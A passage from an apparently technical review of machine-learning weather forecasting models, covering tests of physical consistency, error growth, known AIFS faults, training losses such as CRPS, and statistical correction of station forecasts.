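Here **u** is the horizontal wind, *p*<sub>s</sub> the surface pressure, and *ω* the rate at which the pressure on a moving parcel of air changes, which is negative when the air rises. If air converges at a rate of 0.00001 per second throughout the layer from 1,000 to 500 hPa, *ω* at 500 hPa is −0.5 pascals per second, an ascent of about 7 cm/s, or 250 m an hour.

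Bonavita computed Pangu-Weather's vertical wind this way. He first tested the method on the hindcasts, which include vertical wind for comparison. It worked well over the sea and low ground but not over mountains, where some pressure surfaces lie below the ground, so he averaged only over the sea, for a few days in September 2023. Vertical motion in Pangu-Weather was about 40% weaker than in the hindcasts, which have the same nominal resolution, and about half as strong as in the IFS. Much of the weakening occurred in the first 24 hours.

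For air of a given moisture, water condenses at a rate roughly proportional to how fast the air rises. If the ascent is 40% too weak, the rain that follows from it is also about 40% too light. Learned models that forecast rain learn it as a separate output and don't compute it from the ascent, so their rain forecasts are not necessarily too light by that much. (Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain at all.) The forecasters affected are those who check the rain against the winds.

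### The same tests in 2026

In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) collected nine tests in one open-source package and applied them to ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020. They define effective resolution more strictly than Bonavita did, as the wavelength at which a forecast keeps less than half of ERA5's energy. For geostrophic balance, they calculate the typical mismatch between the wind and height fields and subtract ERA5's own mismatch, so a perfect result is zero.

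| Model | Effective resolution at 12 hours | At 5 days | At 10 days | Excess geostrophic mismatch at 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 112 km | 112 km | 112 km | 0.2 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 486 km | 505 km | 1.8 m/s |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 870 km | 1,127 km | 2.1 m/s |
| FuXi | 334 km | 726 km | 3,128 km | 28.8 m/s |
| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | 315 km | −0.5 m/s |

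For HRES and NeuralGCM, the figure is the shortest wavelength the test can detect on their grids. NeuralGCM is a Google hybrid that solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. GraphCast blurs more than Pangu-Weather, probably because it was trained on sequences of forecast steps up to three days long, which rewards smoothing at longer lead times. FuXi, a Chinese learned model, loses energy at medium scales and gains too much at the finest ones. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect noise between neighboring grid points, which would also explain FuXi's very large geostrophic mismatch.

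The small excess of ageostrophic wind in Pangu-Weather seems to contradict Bonavita, who found too little. The different latitudes the two studies covered may explain this. Bonavita excluded everything within 20 degrees of the equator, while Kasteleyn and colleagues excluded only the area within 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, the Coriolis parameter *f* is a quarter of its value at 45 degrees, so the same small error in the height field produces four times as much spurious wind.

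The package also checks whether a model creates or destroys mass and energy. Over ten days, the atmosphere's total water vapour drifted from ERA5's trend by −0.27% a day in Pangu-Weather and +0.18% in GraphCast. HRES drifted too, by −0.10%, and its total energy drifted more than GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to weather services tuning operational models for accuracy over days rather than for closed budgets. NeuralGCM had the smallest water drift, at 0.02%, but this result does not reflect the model alone, because its archived forecasts lacked surface pressure and the researchers had to use ERA5's.

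Hydrostatic balance ties the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, since warm air takes up more room. The learned models satisfied this balance more exactly than ERA5 does, which Kasteleyn and colleagues take as a sign of smoothing. But they also say that most of ERA5's mismatch comes from interpolation between levels and from data assimilation. A smaller mismatch is therefore not in itself a flaw in the learned models.

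All four learned models are from 2024 or earlier, and none produces the kind of ensemble ECMWF now runs. The archive lacked vertical motion and rain for some models, so the package leaves out both variables.

### Noise on a fine grid

Learned forecasts can break physical balances in ways other than blurring. Bris, the Norwegian model that Pasquini and colleagues tested on storm Poly, has grid points only 2.5 km apart over northern Europe. Six hours ahead, it placed the storm's centre 17 km from the analysed position, compared with 14 km for its physics-based counterpart, MEPS. Its strongest wind was 23.5 m/s, compared with 26.1 m/s in MEPS and 26.4 m/s in the analysis. By these measures, the forecast was decent but a little too smooth.

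At the scale of a few grid points, the height of the 500 hPa surface was noisy. Geostrophic wind is proportional to the height gradient, so a stray difference of 1 m between two points 2.5 km apart implies a wind of 38 m/s, while the same difference over 500 km implies 0.2 m/s. On a grid this fine, almost any noise in the height field is enough to ruin the geostrophic balance, even if the heights are nearly perfect.

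The mismatch grew with lead time in Bris and stayed stable in MEPS. Most of it disappeared when Pasquini and colleagues replaced each value with the average over a square about 32 km wide. Bris does forecast vertical motion, so they could also test the continuity equation directly. In MEPS and the analysis, the spreading of air matched changes in vertical motion, as the equation requires. In Bris, the two matched only in the storm's broad spiral of rising air and were unrelated at small scales.

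Nobody has established the cause. Bris trained on 43 years of data at 31 km but only 3.3 years at 2.5 km, and Pasquini and colleagues suspect this imbalance or the irregular mesh inside the network. They note that a newer version of Bris, trained with a different loss, has better fine structure. A user of the version they tested can get consistent winds by averaging over about 30 km, but loses most of the detail that the fine grid was supposed to provide.

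### Physics scores for extreme weather

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, asked whether learned models reproduce the structure of extreme weather. They assembled 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 of extreme heat, 106 of extreme cold, 275 of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones that made landfall. They chose the events without looking at any forecasts. For each event, they calculated physical diagnostics, such as moisture transport or the warmth of a cyclone's core, once from the forecast and once from ERA5. Ten of the 25 diagnostics apply to every event, and the rest apply only to particular kinds of event.

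The root-mean-square difference *E* between the two versions becomes a score of

$$100\,\exp\!\left[-(E/S)^2\right]$$

where *S* is a fixed tolerance for that diagnostic. An error half as large as the tolerance scores 78, and an error equal to it scores 37.

Forecasts with similar errors in wind, temperature and humidity can get quite different physics scores. For the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were within 10% of each other on each of 15 ordinary error measures, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. In one heatwave, Microsoft's Aurora had errors 26% larger than those of FourCastNet 3 but a higher physics score, 59 against 46. Wang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the difference. Across all events, ranking the seven systems by physics score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, with a correlation of 0.89, so the more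 accurate model usually has the better physical structure too. The correlation was lower for tropical cyclones, at 0.70, so checking the physics separately is most useful for these storms.

The diagnostics are more useful for locating a model's weaknesses than for ranking the models. In heavy rain, GraphCast was closest to ERA5 on the amount of water vapour, while FengWu, a Chinese model, was closest on how the winds carried vapour in and concentrated it. A forecaster with both models could reasonably rely on each for a different part of the same event.

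FengWu ranked first overall with 46.0 points, and NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS), the only physics-based system in the comparison, ranked last with 26.8. Outside the cyclone-specific tests, the score compares forecast and ERA5 point by point, so a realistic front in slightly the wrong place again suffers the double penalty. The GFS's last place therefore doesn't establish that its physics is the worst. The double penalty may also explain why FourCastNet 3, whose members are sharp by design, came last among the learned models with 35.5, although Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Misplacement can't fully explain the GFS's low score, because the GFS also came last in the cyclone tests, which measured structure around each storm's own centre and so removed much of the position error.

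### What agreement with ERA5 can show

The reference used for scoring also explains part of the gap between the GFS and the learned models in that comparison. Those models were trained on reanalysis data and started from ERA5, while the GFS started from its own analysis. When Wang and colleagues scored the GFS against its own analyses, its overall score rose to 30.3 and its cyclone score rose from 41.7 to 50.2. Both scores were still below those of every learned model, but the cyclone gap between the GFS and the weakest learned model shrank from 13 points to 4.

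Kasteleyn and colleagues also found that the choice of reference could change which model looked better. Against ERA5, water vapour in the first 12 hours drifted by −0.20% a day in HRES and +0.06% in Pangu-Weather. Against ECMWF's operational analysis, the figures were −0.06% and +0.21%. At ten days the choice of reference made almost no difference. HRES also moved from behind Pangu-Weather to ahead of all the learned models on realistic temperature profiles when they judged it against its own analysis.

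Researchers still use ERA5 because these tests need complete fields of wind, temperature and moisture at many heights, and no set of observations provides them. A good score means a forecast has the same relations among those fields as ERA5, at the scales ERA5 resolves. ERA5's 31 km grid is too coarse to resolve the inner core of a cyclone, so a good score is weak evidence of accurate peak winds or peak rain. It also doesn't prove that a forecast obeys the laws of physics, since ERA5's own mass and energy budgets don't quite close.

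Pasquini and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking whether the imbalances in Bris were much larger than those in both MEPS and the analysis. This is a fairer test of whether something has gone wrong than asking whether Bris or MEPS was closer to the analysis.

### Tiny errors that don't grow

The tests described so far evaluate one forecast at a time. Another kind starts two forecasts from almost the same state and measures how fast they separate.

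In physics-based simulations, tiny differences between two forecasts grow in three stages. They first grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and other places where vapour condenses, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two forecasts no longer match. The differences then spread outwards and adjust to geostrophic balance. Finally, they grow to the size of weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unrelated. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it sets a limit on forecasting that better observations cannot remove.

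Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that small errors in Pangu-Weather grew as slowly as large ones, with no fast early growth. If the atmosphere behaved this way, reducing the starting error could extend forecasts without limit. For example, if errors doubled every two days whatever their size, an error made 1,000 times smaller would need about ten doublings to grow back, which adds 20 days of useful forecast. Another factor of 1,000 would add another 20 days. If smaller errors double faster, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and the total approaches a limit.

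Selz and Craig repeated the experiment in 2026 with six learned or hybrid models, including GraphCast, Aurora and NeuralGCM. They shrank realistic starting errors by a factor of 1,000 and used the German physics-based model ICON, at a resolution of 2.5 km, as the main reference. None of the six models reproduced the fast error growth for physical reasons. Some showed no fast growth, and in the others it came from numerical noise. In some cases, it disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor.

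The failure may matter little to current users because today's starting errors are large enough for forecasts to skip the first two stages. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, go further and argue that the missing butterfly effect helps to explain why learned models forecast so well. Their cleanest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables that interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and squared-error loss, and varied only how much of the system the training data contained. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable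 at the shortest interval showed the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small scales on large ones, without the errors that small scales would add. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. On ERA5 data, one was still useful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Such backward forecasts should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the information needed to reconstruct the past. The result makes sense if the networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

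The experiment is also evidence that squared error is not the main cause of the missing butterfly effect, since all twelve networks used it. Blurring and slow error growth may therefore need different remedies.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather by running each of its networks on its own. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, while small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour network. This is harder to interpret than the toy system, partly because the 1-hour network has to take 24 times as many steps, and each adds some error of its own. The 1-hour network also produced fine-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and its errors did not necessarily grow fastest where it was raining. That looks a lot like the numerical noise that Selz and Craig described, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues call it only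 "butterfly-like".

They say the effect's absence helps when the aim is to forecast large weather systems some days ahead, but is a defect in a model meant to represent the atmosphere's physics, above all in long climate simulations. They leave open how it affects ensembles several weeks ahead, which depend on errors growing at the right rate.

Learned ensembles can have realistic amounts of fine detail and still handle it wrongly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tracks the wind energy in four of them over five days. In the IFS ensemble, small-scale energy declined during the forecast, as it should if it passes to larger scales. Small-scale energy rose in AIFS ENS and in GenCast, an ensemble from Google DeepMind, and hardly changed in FourCastNet 3. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM came closest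 to the IFS, but had too little fine-scale energy to begin with. Chen and colleagues suspect that the rise in AIFS ENS and GenCast comes from the random noise these models use to make their members differ, which is unrelated from one point to the next.

This evidence is preliminary. All the forecasts started on one day in June 2021. The IFS members also began from perturbed analyses, while the learned ensembles began from ERA5, so some of the energy the IFS lost may have been noise in its starting states.

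### Faults in daily use

For people who work with these forecasts every day, the most informative evidence may be ECMWF's web page *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, which lists faults that the centre or its users have noticed. Some result directly from blurring. The strongest forecast winds around tropical and other cyclones are too weak, and forecast cloud cover tends to fall between 0% and 100%, when in reality it is often one or the other.

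Learned forecasts can also be physically inconsistent. AIFS Single has sometimes forecast rain without cloud, though ECMWF says such inconsistencies are not usually a major problem. The model also predicts tiny amounts of rain over the Sahara, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours, when rain looks impossible.

AIFS repeatedly forecast false rain at the same few grid points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and one in southern Mongolia. The rain could appear day after day under high pressure and a clear sky, usually 1 or 2 mm but sometimes 25 mm. Moldovan and colleagues had added soil moisture to the variables that AIFS forecasts, partly with drought in mind. Training gave soil moisture too much weight, and the network learned an unphysical link between it and rain. ECMWF retrained the model with that weight cut by a factor of 100. The false rain disappeared, overall skill stayed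 the same, and the new version went into service in July 2025.

A few bad points hardly affect a global average, so a fault like this can easily go undetected in the usual scores. But anyone watching the weather at one of those points would have noticed it within days. It was also easy to fix once ECMWF had found the cause, which isn't always true of an error in a physics-based model.

ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that AIFS ENS forecasts have finer detail than those of AIFS Single, except in cloud, but also some new problems. Beyond about ten days, unphysical patterns can appear in sea-level pressure and 1,000 hPa temperature beneath high ground such as the Andes. Few users will need these values, which are extrapolated to a level below ground, but a program that reads the whole field might fail to exclude them.

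ECMWF also keeps a list of known faults in the IFS. An older edition notes that the model can make tropical cyclones more than 50 hPa too shallow in extreme cases, and that showers forming over the sea failed to move inland. The shower fault lasted until an upgrade in 2026, when ECMWF changed how the model represents convection and showers began to travel further inland. The earlier forecasts were consistent with the model's equations but still predicted the wrong amount of rain near the coast.

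The 2 m temperature in AIFS Single forecasts can disagree with the air above because the model learned it from a field that uses station measurements, while ERA5's atmospheric fields above it do not. According to ECMWF, AIFS temperatures in these situations are often much more accurate than those of the IFS.

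## Whether better training restores physical consistency

ECMWF removed the false rain over the Fens by correcting a single weight in the training. Blurred storms and winds that don't fit the pressure field are harder to fix, because no single setting causes them. Developers have tried restricting what a model can output, changing the loss function, writing physical laws into the training, and training on several forecasts at once.

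### Rules built into the output

The simplest remedy is to build the network so that it cannot output impossible values. The pre-operational version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rain. In places its convective rain, which falls from showers and thunderstorms, exceeded its total rain, and it forecast far too much drizzle. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes the final layer that ECMWF added to prevent these errors. For total rain, the layer applies max(0, *x*), which turns negative values into zero. For convective rain, the network now predicts a fraction instead of an amount, and the layer keeps this fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total rain. The network handles snowfall and the separate cloud layers in the same way.

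Developers often set negative rain to zero after the forecast has run. Applying the rule during training helped much more. Rain forecasts improved by up to 12%, and the new version's forecasts were as good as those its predecessor and the IFS made about a day closer to the event. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without the rule for total rain, its scores for summer 2023 fell back to roughly those of the old version.

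Their explanation is that, without the rule, training on squared error pushes up a forecast of −0.2 mm at a dry place as hard as a forecast of 0.25 mm where 0.45 mm fell, since both are 0.2 mm too low. Forecasts for dry places therefore drift up into the range of real drizzle. With the rule, −0.2 mm counts as zero, so there is no error and training doesn't push the forecast up. In one five-day forecast, the version without the rule had light rain at about 60% of grid points and no rain at 10%. With the rule, the figures were 40% and 30%.

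Even with the rule, the forecast that minimizes squared error where rain is possible but uncertain is an average of wet and dry outcomes, which is too light and covers too large an area. AIFS Single still forecasts light rain slightly too often and daily totals above 10 mm too rarely, although its coarse grid also contributes to the shortage of high totals. The rules tie convective rain to total rain, but nothing ties rain to cloud or keeps the atmosphere's total mass and energy constant. Moldovan and colleagues expect violations of conservation to be small next to other errors in forecasts of up to ten days, but haven't measured them.

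### Losses that don't reward blurring

In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tried three changes to the loss function of a machine-learning model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. They used a coarse grid of about 104 km and present the work as a proof of principle.

The first change comes from Subich and colleagues. Their formula for the expected squared error of a partly predictable signal, *σ*² + 1 − 2*σρ*, can also be written as

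$$(\sigma-1)^2 + 2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The first term penalises the wrong strength and the second the wrong position. A model can reduce the second term by shrinking *σ*, which is why blurring pays. The adjusted loss removes that option:

$$(\sigma-1)^2 + 2\max(\sigma^2,1)\,(1-\rho).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a half-strength forecast does best under the ordinary loss. Under the modified loss it scores 1.25, which is worse than the 1 that a full-strength forecast scores under either loss. Training applies the modified loss to each wavelength separately.

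FastNet kept much more fine detail after it was retrained with a different loss, and its average errors rose by only a few percent. The fit between wind and pressure also improved a little, although the new loss scores each variable separately. In the strongest winds of 2022, the version trained on squared error was more likely to combine a low that was too deep with winds that were too weak. The retrained version tended to make the low too shallow and the winds too weak, so its errors were at least consistent with each other.

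The second change adds the horizontal gradients of each field to the loss. FastNet's geostrophic winds had a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh, and the first change had not removed it. Training on gradients removed the pattern, even in forecasts of storm Ciarán five days ahead. But average errors rose, and at long lead times the forecast centre of the storm was well west of its true position.

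The third change concerns wind speed. If a 10 m/s wind could blow from either the west or the south, averaging its eastward and northward components gives a south-westerly wind of only 7 m/s. Dunstan and colleagues scored speed and direction separately and gave speed five times as much weight as direction. Forecast speeds moved closer to the truth, but the strongest winds were still too weak, and directions in strong winds got worse.

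A final version with all three changes had about the same squared error as the original and kept most of the benefits, so some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and realism was avoidable. However, none of these losses includes the equation that links wind to pressure.

### Comparing compressed weather maps

An ordinary loss function adds up the errors in wind, pressure and temperature as if they were unrelated. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* that this is why it does not preserve the relations between variables.

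Suppose errors in the depth of a low and in its winds, measured in standard units, have a correlation of 0.9, because a low that is too deep usually has winds that are too strong. One forecast makes the low too deep and the winds too strong, each by one unit. Another makes the low too deep by one unit and the winds too weak by one unit. Both have a summed squared error of 2. A loss that accounts for the correlation is 1.05 for the first forecast and 20 for the second.

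Nobody can write down all such error correlations for the whole atmosphere, so Fan and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a weather map about 32-fold and then restores it. Errors in the compressed numbers are nearly uncorrelated, so they train the forecast model by comparing the compressed forecast with the compressed reanalysis.

They trained two otherwise identical models, one with this loss and one with an ordinary loss, on a grid of about 1.4 degrees. The ordinary model lost 27% of its kinetic energy by day 10 and 41% by day 20. The model trained with this loss lost 3.6% on average over 30 days. Its ageostrophic wind also stayed within about 2% of ERA5's, relative to the total wind, while the ordinary model's drifted. For the first five days, the two models' average errors differed by less than 2% for 48 of 69 variables, but at longer lead times the ordinary model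 had smaller errors for every variable, as one would expect if it blurred more.

Fan and colleagues also tested which model was the better simulator. They removed all but the largest waves from the starting state and ran both models. The new model rebuilt a realistic amount of fine structure in about two weeks, but the ordinary one stopped at about a quarter of the real amount. The new model also produced better analyses for 66 of the 69 variables in a test with artificial observations, but the results hardly differed with real observations.

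The correlation argument probably doesn't fully explain the sharper maps. For any fixed weighting of squared errors, the best forecast on average is still the conditional mean, so a perfectly trained network would still blur. The sharpness may come more from the autoencoder itself, which is not exactly linear, so the average of two compressed maps isn't the compressed version of their average. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions their derivation requires are unlikely to hold exactly. The method includes no explicit physical law, and it can preserve only relations that the autoencoder has learned.

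### Hydrostatic balance and conservation

Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, wrote a physical law into the training directly: hydrostatic balance, which ties a layer's thickness to its temperature. For two pressure surfaces *p*₁ and *p*₂, at heights *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, they use the approximation

$$\frac{T_1+T_2}{2}=\frac{g}{R\,\ln(p_1/p_2)}\,(Z_2-Z_1),$$

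where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures at the two surfaces, adjusted for moisture, and *R* is the gas constant for dry air.

They first tried to enforce the law by having the network predict the heights and using the formula to calculate the temperatures from them, one level at a time from 850 hPa upwards. This failed because small errors in height caused large errors in temperature. Between 850 and 700 hPa, a 10 m error in the layer's thickness changes the calculated temperature at 700 hPa by about 3.5 °C, and that error then enters the calculation for the next level. The formula was also inaccurate because the model had only a few widely spaced levels.

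Adding a penalty to the loss worked better. ERA5 doesn't satisfy the formula exactly either, so the penalty was very small for imbalances of a size common in ERA5 and heavy for larger ones. Subramaniam and colleagues tested three levels of strictness on forecasts for 2017 and 2018, and the strictest was generally the best. Height forecasts improved substantially from about day 7. At 850 hPa, the average height error reached 60 m about a day later than in the model without the penalty, but temperature and humidity forecasts at that level hardly improved.

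The penalty made some single-step height forecasts worse, so the gain came from how errors developed over many steps. In the lowest layers, the imbalance fell below 0.05 °C, compared with about 0.2 °C in full-resolution ERA5. Smoothing can also produce an unusually exact balance, but one forecast suggests that it wasn't the only cause here. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma, the constrained model had stronger winds than the unconstrained one, although this was only one storm in a deliberately small model.

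*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) describes a version of FuXi that conserves the global mass of dry air, the moisture budget and total energy. The scheme stopped the model from gradually losing moisture and energy, reduced drizzle and improved the usual scores, but it did not restore the missing fine-scale energy. The conservation laws constrain global totals, so a model can satisfy them and still put water in the wrong place. Moldovan and colleagues suspect that a rule against negative values, applied alongside the conservation laws, accounts for some of the reduction in drizzle in such schemes.

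These laws are also easier to impose. In the tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues, the fit between wind and pressure was a bigger problem than hydrostatic balance. But developers can't impose geostrophic balance between wind and pressure as a strict rule, because a realistic forecast must depart from it.

### Training on several forecasts at once

Ensemble training imposes no physics, but it addresses the cause of blurring. To train a model such as AIFS ENS, the developers run the network more than once from the same starting state, with different random noise inside it each time. They score the resulting forecasts, or members, together with the CRPS, adjust the weights and repeat. Lang and Magnusson say that ECMWF used two members in training, but the ECMWF user guide page *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* gives four.

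The "fair" form of the CRPS corrects for the small number of members. With two forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an outcome *y*, it is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts. Otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one.

At either place in the earlier storm example, the pressure will fall by 20 hPa or not change, with equal chances:

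- A network that always forecasts a fall of 10 hPa still has a loss of 10.
- If each member independently forecasts a fall of 20 hPa or no change, with equal chances, both are wrong on only a quarter of occasions. The average loss is 5.
- If each member forecasts either a fall of 40 hPa or a rise of 20 hPa, the outcome always lies between them when they differ. But half the time they agree, and then they miss by 30 hPa on average. The average loss is 15.

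The loss therefore rewards spread, but only as much as the uncertainty in the weather justifies, and a compromise between the two outcomes no longer gives the best score. But if one member is exactly right, the other has no effect on the fair score, however absurd it is. ECMWF prevents this by giving the ordinary CRPS a weight of 5% in the loss.

Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, learn to produce forecasts by removing noise. In training, the developers add varying amounts of random noise to the real next state of the atmosphere, and the network learns to recover the clean state from the noisy one and the preceding weather. To make a forecast, they start from pure noise and run the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time.

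If a storm may strike either A or B, the first pass starts from only noise and produces roughly half a storm at each. The remaining noise happens to resemble a storm at one of them, say A, slightly more than at the other, so the next pass puts more of the storm at A. After enough passes, the map shows a full storm at A and none at B. A run with different noise may end with the storm at B. Each pass still estimates an average, but over fewer possibilities than the one before.

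A diffusion model needs many runs of the network for each forecast step, whereas a model trained on the CRPS needs one. The single run makes it practical to train a CRPS model over long chains of steps. Lang and Magnusson report that ECMWF's CRPS model was more accurate in tests than diffusion models.

### Why separate scores can still produce coherent weather

GenCast learns the distribution of the whole map, so its training avoids a weakness of the CRPS, which scores each place and variable separately. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) shows the problem with simple waves. The "weather" is a sine wave of fixed height and random position, and each forecast is also a sine wave of that height at a random position. A forecast with completely the wrong wavelength gets the same CRPS as one with the right wavelength, because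 both have the same distribution of values at any single point.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) notes that a separate network for every place on Earth could achieve an excellent CRPS at each, yet their combined forecasts would have no coherent weather systems. The paper's own model, FGN, is the method behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. It is trained on this kind of location-by-location score, but the paper finds that it still learns how places and variables vary together.

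Alet and colleagues attribute this to the way randomness enters the network. Each step of an FGN forecast has about 87 million output values, but all the differences between members of one trained network come from 32 random numbers that act on the whole globe. The network can't vary the wind in Paris without varying it elsewhere. They speculate that, under that restriction, the easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places is related.

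FGN outperformed GenCast on quantities that depend on several values at once. Its CRPS was 8.7% better for averages over areas and 7.5% better for the highest value in an area. It was also 4.8% better for wind speed, which combines two wind components, and 7.8% better for the thickness of the layer between 500 and 300 hPa. A stripped-down FGN, with one smaller network and no training on multi-step forecasts, still beat GenCast almost everywhere.

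This is good evidence that FGN's members are not just collections of unrelated local forecasts, but weaker evidence that they are physically consistent. FGN also forecast the individual variables 6.5% better on average, which must account for part of the gain. Beating GenCast doesn't show that the wind fits the pressure field as closely as it does in an analysis. FGN also has artefacts of its own, including a honeycomb pattern in upper-level humidity. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and force unrelated places to vary together.

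### What changed in the AIFS ensemble

ECMWF's user guide for the first operational version of AIFS ENS says that individual members don't have the smoothing seen in AIFS Single and are about as active as IFS forecasts. But it warns that physical consistency is "unlikely to be as good as with IFS". That version of the model also produced traces of rain in deserts far too often, and its cloud fields looked blocky.

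AIFS ENS was prone to small-scale clutter, the opposite of blurring, because it receives separate random noise at each location and the plain CRPS does little to suppress that noise. The first version reduced the clutter by predicting changes relative to a smoothed copy of the previous state. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel tested a more direct method, a multi-scale loss that smooths each map over a few hundred kilometres, then scores the smooth part and the remaining detail separately. In the wave example, such a loss selects the right wavelength. In AIFS it left the forecast scores unchanged, but it removed spurious wiggles from the members' height contours and made them look more like ERA5's.

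Version 2, in service since May 2026, uses this loss. According to ECMWF, it also has the same output rules as AIFS Single, more connections in the part of the network that produces the final map, and more recent training data. Clare and colleagues report fewer artefacts, fewer false traces of rain and more realistic structures at different scales. They say the rules improve physical consistency, which is true for rain and cloud amounts, but they do not report how well the members' winds fit their pressure fields.

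The new loss wasn't designed to improve the fit between variables. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compared twelve losses on a small version of the model. The plain CRPS controlled small scales poorly, and so did a score that treated the whole map of one variable as a single object. Every method that scored different scales explicitly did better, and the weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Larger models or longer training might narrow these differences. But all twelve losses scored each variable separately, so none directly penalised a wind field that was inconsistent with the pressure field.

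An upgrade to AIFS Single on the same day markedly improved its vertical motion. In the previous version, air rose and sank too strongly near the top of the model's atmosphere. The new version reproduces the shape and strength of the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Clare and colleagues note that the better vertical motion did not translate directly into better verification scores. A centre that compared the two versions by those scores alone could have missed the improvement.

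## Whether statistical correction removes the difference at weather stations

Researchers have mostly scored learned and physics-based models against an analysis or reanalysis, but people usually need a forecast for one particular place. If the two kinds of forecast differ at weather stations mainly in errors that recur day after day, statistically correcting both should make them about equally accurate. A difference that remains after a good correction suggests that one forecast contains information about the coming weather that the other lacks.

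### How EMOS corrects a wind forecast

EMOS calculates the centre and width of its corrected distribution from the ensemble's mean and spread. For wind speed, Kocsis and Baran use a normal distribution cut off at zero, because wind speed can't be negative. Its location *μ* and scale *σ* are

$$\mu = a + b^2\,\bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2,$$

where *f̄* is the ensemble mean and *S*² the variance of the members. The numbers *a* and *b* correct the centre, and *c* and *d* correct the width. A fitting procedure picks the four values that would have given the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts at that station.

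Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5, *b*² = 0.8, *c*² = 1 and *d*² = 1.5 (invented values). If the ensemble has a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s, the corrected location is 0.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.3 m/s. The corrected variance is 1 + 1.5 × 0.64 = 1.96, so the standard deviation is 1.4 m/s. If the raw members follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wind above 8 m/s is about 0.6%, and most such 50-member ensembles have no member above that speed. After correction the chance is 2.7%. The correction lowers the expected wind but makes a wind above 8 m/s more than four times as likely, because the raw spread was much too small.

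EMOS has only four coefficients, so it can be fitted with 60 days of data from a single station. But when the training period included extremely strong winds, Kocsis and Baran sometimes got a forecast distribution with a large negative location and a huge scale, which ruined the forecasts. They added a penalty that takes effect when the coefficients become large.

### Quantile regression

EMOS assumes a shape for the distribution. Quantile regression estimates points on the distribution directly, such as the wind speed that the observation has a 90% chance of staying below. The fit minimises the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile *q* at level *τ* and an observation *y* is

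$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At the 90% level, the penalty is 1.8 for an observation 2 m/s above the predicted value and 0.2 for one 2 m/s below it. A prediction that is too low gets nine times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, so the fit raises the prediction until about nine in ten observations fall below it.

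Kocsis and Baran estimate 50 such quantiles. Each is a sum of smooth functions of the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, constrained so that a lower quantile never exceeds a higher one. This method needs far more coefficients than EMOS, and 60 days of data from one station are too few to fit them. Kocsis and Baran therefore sort the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors, and fit one model per group.

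### Correction by neural network

A neural network can use many more predictors than EMOS and can combine them nonlinearly. Like EMOS, the simplest design, a distributional regression network, outputs the location and scale of a normal distribution and is trained to minimise the CRPS. It differs only in the formula that turns the inputs into those two numbers.

In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, Lakatos (2026) compared such networks with EMOS on two-day forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for German stations. When the only predictors were the ensemble mean and spread, EMOS fitted separately at each station beat the simple network by 15% in CRPS for temperature and 27% for wind. The network used the same weights for all stations, and the two predictors did not identify whether a station was on a windy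 summit or in a valley.

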